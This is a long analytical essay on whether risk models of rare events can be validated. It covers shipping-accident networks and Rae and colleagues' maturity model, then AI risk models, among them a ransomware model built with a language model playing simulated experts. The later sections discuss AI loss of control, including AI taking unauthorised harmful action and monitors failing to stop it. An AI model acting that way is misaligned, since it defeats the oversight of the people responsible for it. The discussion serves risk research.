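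A network would need a new baseline if it were moved between files with different shares of very serious accidents. Suppose a network trained on a file where the share is 40 per cent gives an accident a 60 per cent probability of being very serious, which is odds of 1.5. For a file where the share is 24 per cent, the analyst multiplies these odds by (0.24/0.76)/(0.40/0.60), or 0.47, which gives new odds of 0.71 and a probability of 42 per cent. This correction works only if each severity class has the same mix of ships, weather and other factors in both files, and a test in the new waters would show whether it does.

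### What a file of accidents leaves out

The chance of a very serious accident on a voyage is a product of two probabilities:

P(very serious accident) = P(accident) × P(very serious | accident)

Accident records can show how likely an accident is to be very serious, but not how likely a voyage is to have an accident. Leaving out accident frequency can reverse a ranking of ship types by risk. In Cao and colleagues' network, an accident has a 71.1 per cent chance of being very serious if the ship is a fishing vessel and 25.7 per cent if it is a bulk carrier. Suppose, for illustration, that fishing vessels have one accident per 1,000 voyages and bulk carriers have four. Bulk carriers would then have 1.03 very serious accidents per 1,000 voyages, against 0.71 for fishing vessels. A safety authority that used the network to decide which ships to inspect could choose the wrong group, even if every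 probability in the network was correct.

Records of ships or people without accidents would help with this problem, but better predictions of severity would not solve it. Zhang's survey of seafarers, described earlier, included people without accidents. Zhang chose injuries partly because they are common enough that the data need not come from experts' opinions. One check compared the network's overall probabilities with the raw survey data. This can catch errors in building the network, but it does not test prediction, because a network should reproduce the averages of the data that trained it. A survey also misses anyone who died or left the profession after an injury.

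Hänninen and Kujala's cross-validated study of port inspections is closer to what forecasting shipping accidents requires, because inspection records can include many ships that had no accident.

However, inspected ships are not a random sample of traffic. Wang and colleagues explain that port authorities in the Asia-Pacific region class ships as low, standard or high risk by type, age, past detentions and other indicators, under a system modelled on the European one. If inspectors visit high-risk ships more often, accidents will be more common in the data than in traffic as a whole. The existing risk classes would also make a good baseline, because a port gains little from a network that predicts accidents no better than they do.

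Researchers can estimate accident probabilities using only a sample of safe voyages. Suppose a waterway has 200 accidents in a million voyages, and they train a network on all 200 and a random sample of 2,000 safe voyages. Accidents make up 9 per cent of the training data, so the network's probabilities will be far too high. Since the sample contains one in 500 of the safe voyages, the researchers can correct the probabilities by dividing the odds by 500. If the network gives a voyage a 20 per cent probability of an accident, the odds are 0.25. Dividing by 500 gives odds of 0.0005, or a probability of 0.05 per cent, which is two and a half times the waterway's average of 0.02 per cent.

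The researchers would test the corrected forecasts on a later period, comparing their Brier score with that of a constant forecast of 0.02 per cent. The constant forecast would score about 0.0002, which looks excellent only because accidents are so rare, so the researchers should report the skill score. The precision of the result would depend mainly on the number of accidents in the later period. With only ten, a few lucky or unlucky cases could change the skill score considerably, even if the test included hundreds of thousands of safe voyages.

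## Whether a model of rare accidents can be validated at all

A prediction test for the rarest accidents will have no accidents to score. *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) points out that if an analysis predicts one major accident per million years, a plant's forty accident-free years are "negligible evidence" that the analysis was correct. Some theorists conclude that such analyses cannot meet the usual standards of science. Others argue that an analysis should be judged by other criteria, such as how faithfully it reports the analysts' beliefs, how carefully they worked or whether it improves decisions.

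Doubts about whether risk assessments can be validated date back to the first issue of *Risk Analysis*, the field's main journal. According to Aven and colleagues, Alvin Weinberg and Robert Cumming concluded there that risk assessment is not a scientific method in the traditional sense, because it includes questions that people can put to science but science cannot answer. The chance of a very rare event is one such question. Cumming added, in a passage quoted in *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), that assessors must give answers anyway, because people will make decisions with or without them.

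### Accuracy and honest belief

Aven and Heide examined whether risk analysis is reliable and valid, and divided both requirements into narrower criteria. One reliability criterion is agreement between people who apply the same method. Two of their four validity criteria, which Rae and colleagues quote, differ greatly. An analysis is valid under V1 to the extent that its numbers are close to the true risk, and under V2 to the extent that its probabilities adequately describe the assessor's own uncertainty.

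For the pump, V1 compares the figure of 0.0065 with the fraction of pump-years in which such pumps leak. V2 requires only that the figure match the assessor's uncertainty about a release, so the network could satisfy V2 even if the pumps leaked ten times as often as the figure implies.

V2 is still a real requirement. An expert who enters 0.3 only to fill a blank in a table has not described a belief. The network's output may also surprise the person who supplied its inputs. If an engineer agrees with all six of the pump's probabilities but finds the output of 0.0065 far too high, at least one of these judgements does not express what the engineer believes.

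Aven and Heide contrast Bayesian analysis, in which probabilities express belief, with approaches based on relative frequency. These include traditional statistics and the "probability of frequency" approach, in which the analyst assumes a true frequency exists and describes beliefs about it with a probability distribution. According to Rae and colleagues, Aven and Heide found that traditional statistics is unlikely to meet V1 in practice and that the probability of frequency approach definitely will not.

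The pump shows why V1 is hard to meet. Three releases in 460 pump-years are compatible with any yearly rate from about 0.0013 to 0.019, a fourteenfold range. An analyst who gives the rate an equally wide distribution represents the uncertainty honestly but has not measured the rate accurately.

How much accuracy an analysis needs depends on the decision. If the legal limit is 0.001 releases a year, the whole range from 0.0013 to 0.019 lies above it, and the company knows it must act. Rae and colleagues give an example with much less room for error. If an aircraft may have at most one dangerous fault per million flight hours and the estimate is 0.8, an error of more than 0.2 could make an unsafe aircraft appear to meet the target. V1 is therefore a more useful criterion when the analyst first states how large an error would change the decision.

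Aven (2011) reaches a similar conclusion in *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Quantitative Risk Assessment*, after three case studies on accident data, the siting of a liquefied gas plant and the design of a safety system. The reliability and validity criteria are "not in general satisfied", though some analyses meet them under certain conditions, depending on their aim and the view of risk they are based on.

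### The expert's mental model

In *On the validation of risk analysis*, Rosqvist (2010) replied to Aven and Heide. He partly agreed with them but proposed different interpretations of their validity criteria, especially for systems where accidents are unlikely but severe. Rosqvist argues that the key to understanding validation is the mental model an expert uses when assessing a probability.

This suggests examining the expert's reasoning as well as the probability they give. An engineer who puts the probability of a release at 0.3 might be picturing an old seal that has hardened and cracks when the pressure rises. A laboratory can test whether old seals harden and at what pressure they crack, without waiting for a release. The test could show that the engineer was picturing the wrong kind of seal.

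Laboratory tests can support the arrow from ageing to release much more easily than the probability in the table, which they could not settle. Two engineers who agree on how seals crack may still give 0.1 and 0.5, because they disagree about how many seals have hardened enough to crack or how high the pressure usually gets.

Rosqvist's earlier thesis, *On the use of expert judgement in the qualification of risk assessment* (2003), dealt with what determines a decision-maker's confidence in an assessment. Well-explained reasoning may deserve more confidence, but it can also be persuasive when it is wrong.

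### A true risk or a reported judgement

V1 and V2 reflect a disagreement about what risk is. According to Goerlandt and Montewka, realists consider risk a physical attribute of a system that analysts try to estimate. They usually make decisions by comparing the estimate with a fixed limit. Constructivists consider risk something that people attribute to a system, so an analysis expresses the analysts' judgement and knowledge. Strong constructivists give fear and voluntary exposure the same standing as probability. In a third approach, called proceduralist, scientists, officials and the people at risk work out a shared description. Realist approaches dominate the maritime applications that Goerlandt and Montewka reviewed.

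An advantage of realism is that a model can be plainly wrong, but it is difficult to decide which true risk the model should match. The same pump has a yearly release probability of 0.0065 as a member of the whole population, 0.034 if its seal has aged, and 0.3 if the line is also overpressured. Aven and colleagues say that analysts who use a frequentist probability have to justify treating the situation as repeatable. That is easy for a thousand similar pumps, but it is much less clear what would count as a repetition for a single platform of unusual design.

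The network for tanker oil spills described earlier shows how a constructivist analysis works. Goerlandt and Montewka divide the analysis into two stages. In the first, which is mainly for expert reviewers, the network calculates probabilities, and the analysts rate the evidence behind them, test alternative hypotheses and assess the effect of their assumptions. In the second, experts use this material to give decision-makers a lower and an upper probability and a rating of the evidence. The interval reflects the experts' unwillingness to be more precise and does not mean that a true probability lies inside it. Goerlandt and Montewka intend the model as an argument and an aid to thinking.

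This position is coherent, but readers may not use the numbers as intended. Rae and colleagues describe an analyst who reports that the risk is 1 in 100 million a year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct. The audience may remember only the number.

The omitted condition can affect the risk more than anything in the calculation. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has missed a cause that would make the accident a 1-in-1,000 event each year. That possibility alone contributes an annual risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the reported risk. Aven and colleagues note that an analyst's probability is conditional on background knowledge, but a decision-maker needs one that allows for that knowledge being wrong.

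### Scoring degrees of belief

A probability can be tested against evidence even if it is treated as a degree of belief. The Brier score uses only the stated probability and the outcome, so it works whether or not a true probability exists. An analyst who assigns 2 per cent to each of 500 independent events should expect about ten to happen. If 30 happen, the analyst's beliefs were poor, even if the analyst reported them honestly.

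Treating probability as a degree of belief makes it easier to collect a test set. If an analyst gave a leaking seal, a dropped container and a failed crane brake a probability of 2 per cent each, all three predictions can count towards the analyst's calibration. A frequentist would hesitate to treat the three events as repetitions of one situation.

Rare events remain a problem because a wrong forecast can score better than a correct one. Suppose an analyst gives each of 500 plants a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 for a major fire, when the true probability is 1 in 1,000. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the plants has a major fire that year, and the analyst would then score slightly better than one who gave the correct probability.

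Analysts can be scored on more common events instead, such as valve failures and false alarms. Poor scores would be a good reason to distrust their estimates for major fires, but good scores would be a weaker reason to trust them, because an analyst may know how often valves stick without knowing how often a stuck valve leads to a major fire. Scoring the parts of a network also doesn't test for causes that the network omits.

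### Three claims and a maturity model

Rae and colleagues treat risk analysis as an engineering method and judge it by the claims people make for it. The strongest claim is that its estimate of total risk is accurate enough to support correct decisions. A weaker claim is that quantification improves safety measurably more than similar work without numbers. The weakest is that quantification has some benefit, though not necessarily more than the alternatives.

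Rae and colleagues reject the accuracy claim because a method cannot be accurate if different teams get very different answers, as happened in the benchmark exercises. This is a strong argument against trusting any given analysis, but it does not show that every analysis is inaccurate, since one of the teams may have been close to the truth, though nobody could tell which. The teams also chose their own methods, so the exercises were a harsher test than having different teams apply the same method. Rae and colleagues found no study that contradicted the benchmarks, but the Dutch comparison described earlier is a partial exception.

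Neither side has much direct evidence. The few studies that compared estimates with outcomes dealt with frequent events in parts of larger systems. Rae and colleagues traced a critics' published claim, that fault trees often underestimate risk by many orders of magnitude, to a hypothetical assertion in a doctoral thesis.

Rae and colleagues argue that most risk analyses go untested because risk analysis matters most where even one accident is unacceptable. Users therefore have to rely on evidence that the analysts worked properly. To make this easier to judge, Rae and colleagues devised a maturity model that lists 78 flaws at four levels. To reach a level, an analysis must be free of the flaws at every level below it.

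| Level | Number of flaws | Examples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | 12 | Missing sources, methods or system boundary | Reviewers cannot tell whether the analysts worked properly |
| 2. Invalid | 36 | No human error; obviously unrealistic results; no peer review | Errors in the analysis far outweigh the uncertainty under study |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | 22 | False assumptions of independence; no rival models | Errors may distort the result but probably do not dominate it |
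| 4. Accurate but challengeable | 8 | Disputed data or extrapolation | Competent people can reasonably disagree |
| Ω. Ideal | 0 | None | No systematic uncertainty remains; nobody can reach this level |

In their experience, the most common mistake in probability calculations is treating dependence incorrectly. In one analysis, the analysts estimated a probability of 10⁻⁷² that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed, because they had assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently. A failure probability of one in a million per bolt would give this figure. But if there were also a one-in-a-million chance that all twelve bolts came from a defective batch and would fail together, the true probability would be at least 10⁻⁶.

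The list of flaws is a good guide for reviewers. The Istanbul Strait network would be at Level 2 because its accident probabilities of 30 to 40 per cent are obviously unrealistic for ordinary passages. A reviewer could put the pump network with the tenfold error at Level 2 after comparing its leak rates with a database. An error of the same size for a major fire, which has no comparable database, could reach Level 4.

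Rae and colleagues checked their list of 78 flaws against nine published peer reviews, on subjects including nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle, a landfill and food safety. All but two of the flaws appeared in at least one review, so the list is realistic. The check is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because they added a flaw whenever they found a new one in their sources. None of the nine reviews concerned a ship, an offshore installation or a chemical plant.

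The graded analyses were not a representative sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of analyses reaches each level. However, six of the nine reviews criticised an assessment for not arranging to confirm its estimates or assumptions with later evidence. This is a Level 3 flaw, and analysts could often correct it with little effort by naming in advance the leaks, alarms or valve failures to be counted.

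### Whether good process gives good numbers

A maturity level is evidence of accuracy only if analyses at higher levels tend to have smaller errors. That seems likely for the worst flaws, since an analysis that ignores human error will usually miss part of the risk. But Rae and colleagues call their model a hypothesis and acknowledge limited evidence on how well expert reviewers find flaws.

They also cite a study by Suokas and Pyy that compared hazard analyses of chemical plants with later accidents and incidents at the same plants. The analyses had missed a significant number of the hazards that appeared in operation. They were best at finding physical failures and worst at finding management and design problems. This kind of study tests the hazard analysis process against later events without needing a major accident, but it tests only the list of hazards, not their probabilities.

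Rating the quality of an analysis is itself difficult. Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, examine a scheme by Roger Flage and Terje Aven that rates the knowledge behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak. The rating depends on how well analysts understand the phenomena, how good the data are, whether experts agree and how reasonable the assumptions are. In a revised version, each of these four criteria is rated separately, and the overall rating is the weakest of the four.

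Goerlandt and Reniers show that this rule has odd consequences. An analysis with strong data, agreement and assumptions but no model is rated "strong" overall. If the analyst adds a crude model as an extra check, the rating falls to "weak". An analysis without data could be rated "weak" because data are missing, or "strong" if the assessor decides that data are not relevant. Of the 81 possible combinations of ratings, 65 produce an overall rating of "weak". Because data on rare accidents are nearly always poor, the scheme would rate almost every model of them "weak". This is a fair warning, but it does not help analysts choose between models.

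Researchers could test whether process predicts accuracy by using events common enough to count. For example, reviewers could grade 60 estimates of leak frequency without seeing the leak records, and researchers could then compare each estimate with the leaks of the following years. If Level 2 estimates were typically wrong by a factor of ten and Level 4 estimates by a factor of two, the grades would deserve some weight. Applying that result to major fires would still be an extrapolation, but a smaller one than relying on process with no such evidence.

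### Whether using a model improves decisions

When there are too few accidents to test an analysis against, it can also be judged by whether it helps people make better decisions. An analysis that does so has pragmatic validity, even if its numbers are inaccurate. George Apostolakis defended risk analysis on these grounds in 2004. As Rae and colleagues summarise his argument, quantification helps people prioritise scenarios, communicate, combine knowledge from different disciplines and see where they need more information.

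Some of these benefits don't require accurate probabilities. A team drawing the pump network may notice that nobody inspects the seals, and fix this before anyone has estimated a probability. Other decisions depend on the numbers. Suppose a release costs £1 million, and replacing seals before they age prevents about 0.003 releases per pump-year, which saves £3,000. If early replacement costs £1,000 per pump-year, the company should do it, but a company using the network with the tenfold error would estimate the saving at £300 and decide against it. If replacement costs £100, the company would correctly replace the seals using either network. Pragmatic validity therefore depends on the decision as well as the model, and sometimes requires the accuracy it was supposed to replace.

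There is very little evidence that risk analyses improve decisions. Rae and colleagues searched for studies of whether quantification gives more safety for its cost than other methods, and concluded that nobody had tested this scientifically. Practitioners believe that it helps, but without a comparison group they cannot know what they would have achieved with a cheaper method. Rae and colleagues think that analysis, done well, "probably helps people design safer systems". They also warn that claiming some benefit is a poor defence of an expensive technique, because the money could have paid for other safety work.

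Studies that appeal to a model's usefulness do not necessarily measure it. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* presents its reality check, benchmark and peer review of the risk barometer as ways to establish pragmatic validity. None of the three measured whether operators made different decisions with the barometer or whether leaks became less frequent. Goerlandt's thesis, *Risk analysis in maritime transportation*, includes the use of a model among its criteria for evaluating an analysis, alongside plausibility, values and process. This gives reviewers a reason to ask about use, but they still have to observe decisions to find out.

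A company could fairly easily find out whether an analysis changes its decisions. It could write down, before it sees the results, which safety measures it would choose, and compare this list with its later choices. To find out whether the changes were improvements, researchers would need to compare outcomes. Suppose they randomly chose 100 of 200 sites, each with 15 pumps, to use a network for five years. The other 100 sites would have about 49 releases. If the network halved the release rate, the difference would probably be clear. If it prevented a fifth of releases, the expected difference would be only ten, about one standard error, and the trial would probably not detect it.

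## Network models of AI catastrophe and the checks made on them

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have even fewer accidents to learn from than safety engineers do. Several research groups have adopted the engineers' tools, including fault trees and Bayesian networks. Most of their estimates concern misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for example by breaking into a company's computers. It has proved much harder to quantify loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them.

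### From fault trees to networks of cyberattacks

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) presented an early model of loss of control, a fault tree of ways an AI far more intelligent than humans could cause a catastrophe. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (Clarke et al., 2022) mapped the assumptions behind arguments about advanced AI. Critics can check such diagrams for missing branches, but there is no record of catastrophes to compare them with.

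*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, is closer to industrial practice. An assessor looks for hazards in a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and then traces how each hazard could lead to harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

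P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The assessor places the result in a broad band instead of stating an exact probability. Even a broad band may be too narrow, because overestimating each of the three probabilities by a factor of three makes the product 27 times too high.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model is too dangerous. AI companies have promised to act if a model gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help, but most put no number on these words. A network would use variables such as the quality of the attack code the AI writes to estimate the probability of crossing a defined limit. The researchers would treat expert opinion as a set of imaginary cases and add real cases as they arrive, which is the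 remedy Rohmer described for industrial networks. They illustrate the approach with phishing and include validation among the steps of building a network. The output would be an absolute probability, which is the hardest kind of claim to validate.

The research organisation SaferAI has gone furthest in quantifying these models. It began with a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which experts estimated a single risk factor from AI systems' scores on a hacking test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) then explained that networks might suit cybersecurity because attacks spread between connected systems, and because a widely used scoring system for software flaws largely ignores how likely anyone is to exploit them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray,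 Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine networks for attacks ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

### A ransomware model, from benchmark score to dollars

One of the nine networks covers gangs of about ten criminals who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. A gang enters through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. The network multiplies four factors:

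Yearly harm = gangs × attempts per gang × P(success) × harm per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm without AI. They estimated that there were 700 ransomware "affiliates", who carry out attacks with software rented from its developers. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, and estimated that about 10 of those gangs attack firms of this size, both copy and encrypt data, and enter through a software flaw.

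They had three estimates of how many attempts a gang makes each year: 150 based on its working hours, 350 based on records of successful attacks, and 400 based on the income needed to keep it motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

The second of these estimates depends on what "affiliate" means. The records show roughly three to six successful attacks per affiliate per year. The researchers treated an affiliate as one person here and multiplied by ten, which gave about 35 successes per gang. Elsewhere, they define an affiliate as the whole gang. On that definition, the records give only three to six successes per gang, while the finished model implies 13.

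The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps: getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, exploring the network, spreading through it, collecting data, keeping in contact with the malware, sending the data out and encrypting the files.

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

Published statistics informed some of these figures, but the researchers found little data on how often each step succeeds. For the second step they assumed 50 per cent, with a range of 20 to 90 per cent.

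Each later probability must apply to firms whose defences have already failed at the earlier steps. Suppose half of all firms are weak, so that each of two steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and half are strong, so that each succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Both steps then succeed 41 per cent of the time, because most attacks that pass the first step are against weak firms. Multiplying the average success rates of 50 per cent for each step gives only 25 per cent. Murray and colleagues correctly asked for probabilities conditional on the previous step, but if an expert gives an overall average instead, the product will be too low.

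To add AI to the network, they used two standard sets of test tasks, Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws. They converted each score into the hardest task that the AI could supposedly do. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of had solved five of the 47 tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so they assumed that the AI could do the 14 easiest tasks. They entered the 14th task in the network, although the system had solved only the 3rd and 5th of those 14.

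They then asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts and estimate the factors for criminals with access to such an AI. The table shows the product of the most likely values without AI and with the AI of October 2025.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Basis of the figure without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | Counts of criminal groups, reduced by partly assumed shares |
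| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | Mostly judgement |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | Mostly judgement |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | Surveys of victims and data on ransom payments |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | $258 million | Product of the four rounded figures above (the figure with AI uses unrounded ones) |

Harm per success is the value best supported by data. It combines $650,000 in recovery costs, taken from a survey, with an average ransom of $550,000, which about 30 per cent of victims pay. The increases in the second column come from the simulated experts, except for small changes introduced when the software fits curves to the estimates. None is based on observed attacks. Some of the links to the benchmarks are also weak. The researchers linked the success of ransom negotiations to Cybench because it includes cryptography, but acknowledged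 that neither benchmark was ideal for this.

Multiplying most likely values is a crude method, and Murray and colleagues' main results come from a simulation that draws every factor from a range. With AI, the most likely yearly harm in the simulation is about $103 million. The $102 million figure without AI is a different statistic, so the closeness of the two does not show that AI adds no harm. The simulation's 90 per cent range runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200.

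### Checks on the cyberattack models

The next table sorts the checks that Murray and colleagues report by kind, separating the risk without AI from the increase due to AI.

| Kind of check | Risk without AI | Increase due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Contribution of each factor to the uncertainty | The same, and each factor's share of the increase |
| Expert review | One expert for each model | One expert for all the simulated experts' estimates |
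| Independent repeat | Empty | Nine human experts compared with the simulated ones, for the ransomware model |
| Comparison with records | Ransom payments and criminals' incomes, for the ransomware model | Empty |
| Out-of-sample test | Empty | Empty |

The researchers' sensitivity analysis used Shapley values, which divide a result fairly among its causes. Because the model multiplies its factors together, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which it increases. If AI doubled the probability of success and increased the number of gangs by half, harm would triple, and the method would attribute 63 per cent of the rise to success and 37 per cent to the gangs. The shares are calculated from the model's input estimates, so they cannot show whether those estimates are right.

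A check on the direction of change revealed more. The researchers told the simulated experts that the AI could do a given task and all easier ones, so their risk estimates should never have fallen as the task got harder. In some cases they did fall, while the human experts' total rose steadily with difficulty. This check resembles the first condition of the three-axiom test. The model partly failed it, which shows that such tests can catch errors when nobody has chosen inputs to make the model pass.

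Two of the nine models also implied that AI reduces harm. The simulated experts gave reasons such as the AI misleading skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also attribute the result to the skewed shape of the estimates. For most quantities without a fixed upper limit, they calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the most likely number of gangs is 10 and the range is 1 to 40, the average is 13.5. A simulated expert who narrows the range to between 5 and 15 without changing the most likely number lowers the average to 10, which reduces expected harm by about a quarter.

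Expert review was limited, with only one specialist checking each model of risk without AI. The researchers usually accepted any corrections. They acknowledge that seeing a finished model may have biased the reviewers towards its numbers. A single reviewer also cannot show how much experts disagree.

The comparison between simulated and human experts is the most informative check. Nine of the 43 specialists approached agreed to take part. They gave estimates for the ransomware model, then revised them after discussion. The simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The human group's figure for the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated group's, so in those cases at least one group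 must have been wrong by a factor of more than three. Both groups used the same diagram and the same figures for risk without AI, so two teams that built their own models would probably have differed more.

Using language models to estimate this risk is also problematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the role of the experts, and its own Cybench score helped to define the AI whose effects it was estimating. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn of this circularity in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 specialists. They add that language models' estimates of cyber risk have been coherent and plausible in direction, but that researchers have not yet shown these estimates to be accurate in absolute terms.

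Murray and colleagues made one comparison with a recorded total. In their model, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or roughly $20 million for all ten. The gangs have 100 members, out of an estimated 3,000 people in the whole trade. If ransoms per person are about the same across the trade, they total $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

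This comparison could have exposed a large error in income per criminal, but not in the number of gangs. With 20 gangs instead of 10, the model's ransoms would double to $40 million, but the gangs would also contain twice as many people, 200 of the 3,000, so scaling up to all 3,000 would still give $600 million. The comparison also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80 per cent of the harm per attack, and does not test the effect of AI.

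### What the modellers want from the numbers

Murray and colleagues do not yet recommend using their exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, and the report serves that purpose well. A reader can trace the 350 attempts a year back to the records and see that the meaning of "affiliate" matters, which would be impossible if the researchers had only called the risk "high".

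They also consider the models useful for setting priorities, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the models, for example, the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest cause of the increase in harm. But that finding comes from simulated experts, whose estimates were much lower than those of humans for quantities and similar for probabilities. This bias would make extra attempts look less important than better attacks. A company that followed the ranking might spend too little on coping with a larger number of attacks.

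The choice of scenarios limits the conclusions too. The researchers included only attacks for which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the increase in seven of the nine models is not independent evidence that AI makes cyberattacks worse. They also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not adapt, which probably makes the estimates too high. But nine scenarios leave out much of what attackers might do. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may give only lower bounds on risk because of such omissions, and that these methods are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe.

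The researchers have more demanding long-term aims for such models, which they hope will help companies decide whether to release an AI and help regulators set limits on risk. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper gives an example of such a limit, which is 90 per cent confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. The ransomware model's range includes values above and below $1 billion, so a regulator using that limit could not tell whether the AI of October 2025 had crossed it.

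The methodology paper's abstract describes the approach as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. Applying a method nine times shows that it is workable, but not how accurate its results are. Elsewhere, the paper has a better idea of validation, which is that modellers should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly totals do not change.

Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers should build several models with different assumptions, and that agreement on which safeguard works best may matter more than agreement on the amount of harm. The ammonia benchmark is a reason for caution about such agreement, because the teams that agreed on a ranking had drawn on a common pool of failure data. AI risk models could easily share benchmarks, lists of attack steps and even the language model that supplies the estimates.

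### Misuse and loss of control

Cyberattacks are probably the easiest AI risk to model, because many have already happened. The methodology paper describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the same paper notes that the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on their frequency. But most of that record predates capable AI, so it constrains estimates of the risk without AI much more than estimates of the risk with it.

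Even for cyberattacks, the records have serious gaps. According to Jackson and colleagues, sources differ widely on how much damage attacks cause, and databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will also find it harder to observe what attackers could do without it, so the baseline from which SaferAI measures every increase will become less certain.

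Loss of control over AI has no comparable history. SaferAI intends its methodology to cover this risk too, but the ransomware formula does not transfer easily. Modellers would have to replace the number of gangs and attempts, perhaps with the number of AI systems in use and how often each has an opportunity to escape control. They would also have to estimate the absolute risk directly, because the risk without AI is zero and cannot serve as a baseline to multiply by an estimated increase. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty for kinds of cyberattack that do not yet occur.

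Another obstacle is the lack of a standard list of steps. SaferAI took the stages of its attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used, but Jackson and colleagues report that no equivalent exists for loss of control. Two teams could therefore divide the same scenario into quite different steps, as the teams in the ammonia exercise did, and have trouble comparing their results.

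*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) comes closest to testing predictions of this risk. It multiplies several factors rated from an AI's behaviour to give a score meant to show how near the AI is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. Across models and scenarios, the scores had a correlation of 0.57 with failures in long simulated tasks run in closed environments. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro failed more often despite similar capabilities, so behaviour seems to provide information that a test of ability alone would miss.

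The result is encouraging because the score could have failed to predict anything. But the correlation would still be 0.57 if every score were divided by ten, so the test supports using the score to compare AI systems but doesn't show how to convert it into a probability of losing control. The failures also occurred in settings the researchers designed, and an AI might behave differently in ordinary use, where it has different tools and instructions and people may or may not be watching.

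## Observations that could test a model of AI catastrophe

The models in the previous section break an AI catastrophe into steps, and people can observe some of those steps before a catastrophe happens. Each observation tests one part of a model, much as a count of stuck valves tests one part of a model of refinery fires.

### A chain of five links

The table gives an illustrative chain in two versions, one for misuse and one for loss of control.

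| Link | Misuse: a deliberate outbreak | Loss of control | What people could observe beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI enables an amateur to make a dangerous virus | AI can break into well-defended computers | Laboratory trials and test tasks |
| Attempt | Someone tries | AI takes harmful action that nobody authorised | Police records; behaviour in tests and incidents |
| Access | They obtain the materials | AI has the connections and permissions it needs | Audits of suppliers and computer systems |
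| Failed safeguards | Nobody notices in time | Monitors and staff do not stop it | Staged attempts |
| Escalation | The disease spreads widely | The damage grows beyond recovery | Very little |

A model multiplies the five probabilities, each conditional on the links before it. Suppose each is 0.2 for a given year, with a 95 per cent range that extends a factor of three either way. The product is 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,100. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the combined factor is:

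exp(√5 × ln 3) ≈ 12

The yearly risk could therefore be anywhere from about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 270. If researchers pin down three links exactly, only two uncertain ones remain:

exp(√2 × ln 3) ≈ 5

The range then narrows to between about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 660. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000 still could not tell whether the risk exceeded it.

If the errors all go in the same direction, they multiply to a factor of 3⁵, or 243, for five uncertain links and 3², or 9, for two. This could happen if one group of experts, or one language model, supplied every probability and its estimates were consistently too high or too low.

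The benefit also depends on which links researchers measure. If escalation is uncertain by a factor of 100 and the other four links by a factor of three each, the whole chain is uncertain by a factor of about 160. Measuring the other four perfectly would only reduce the chain's uncertainty to a factor of 100.

### Whether AI helps novices in a laboratory

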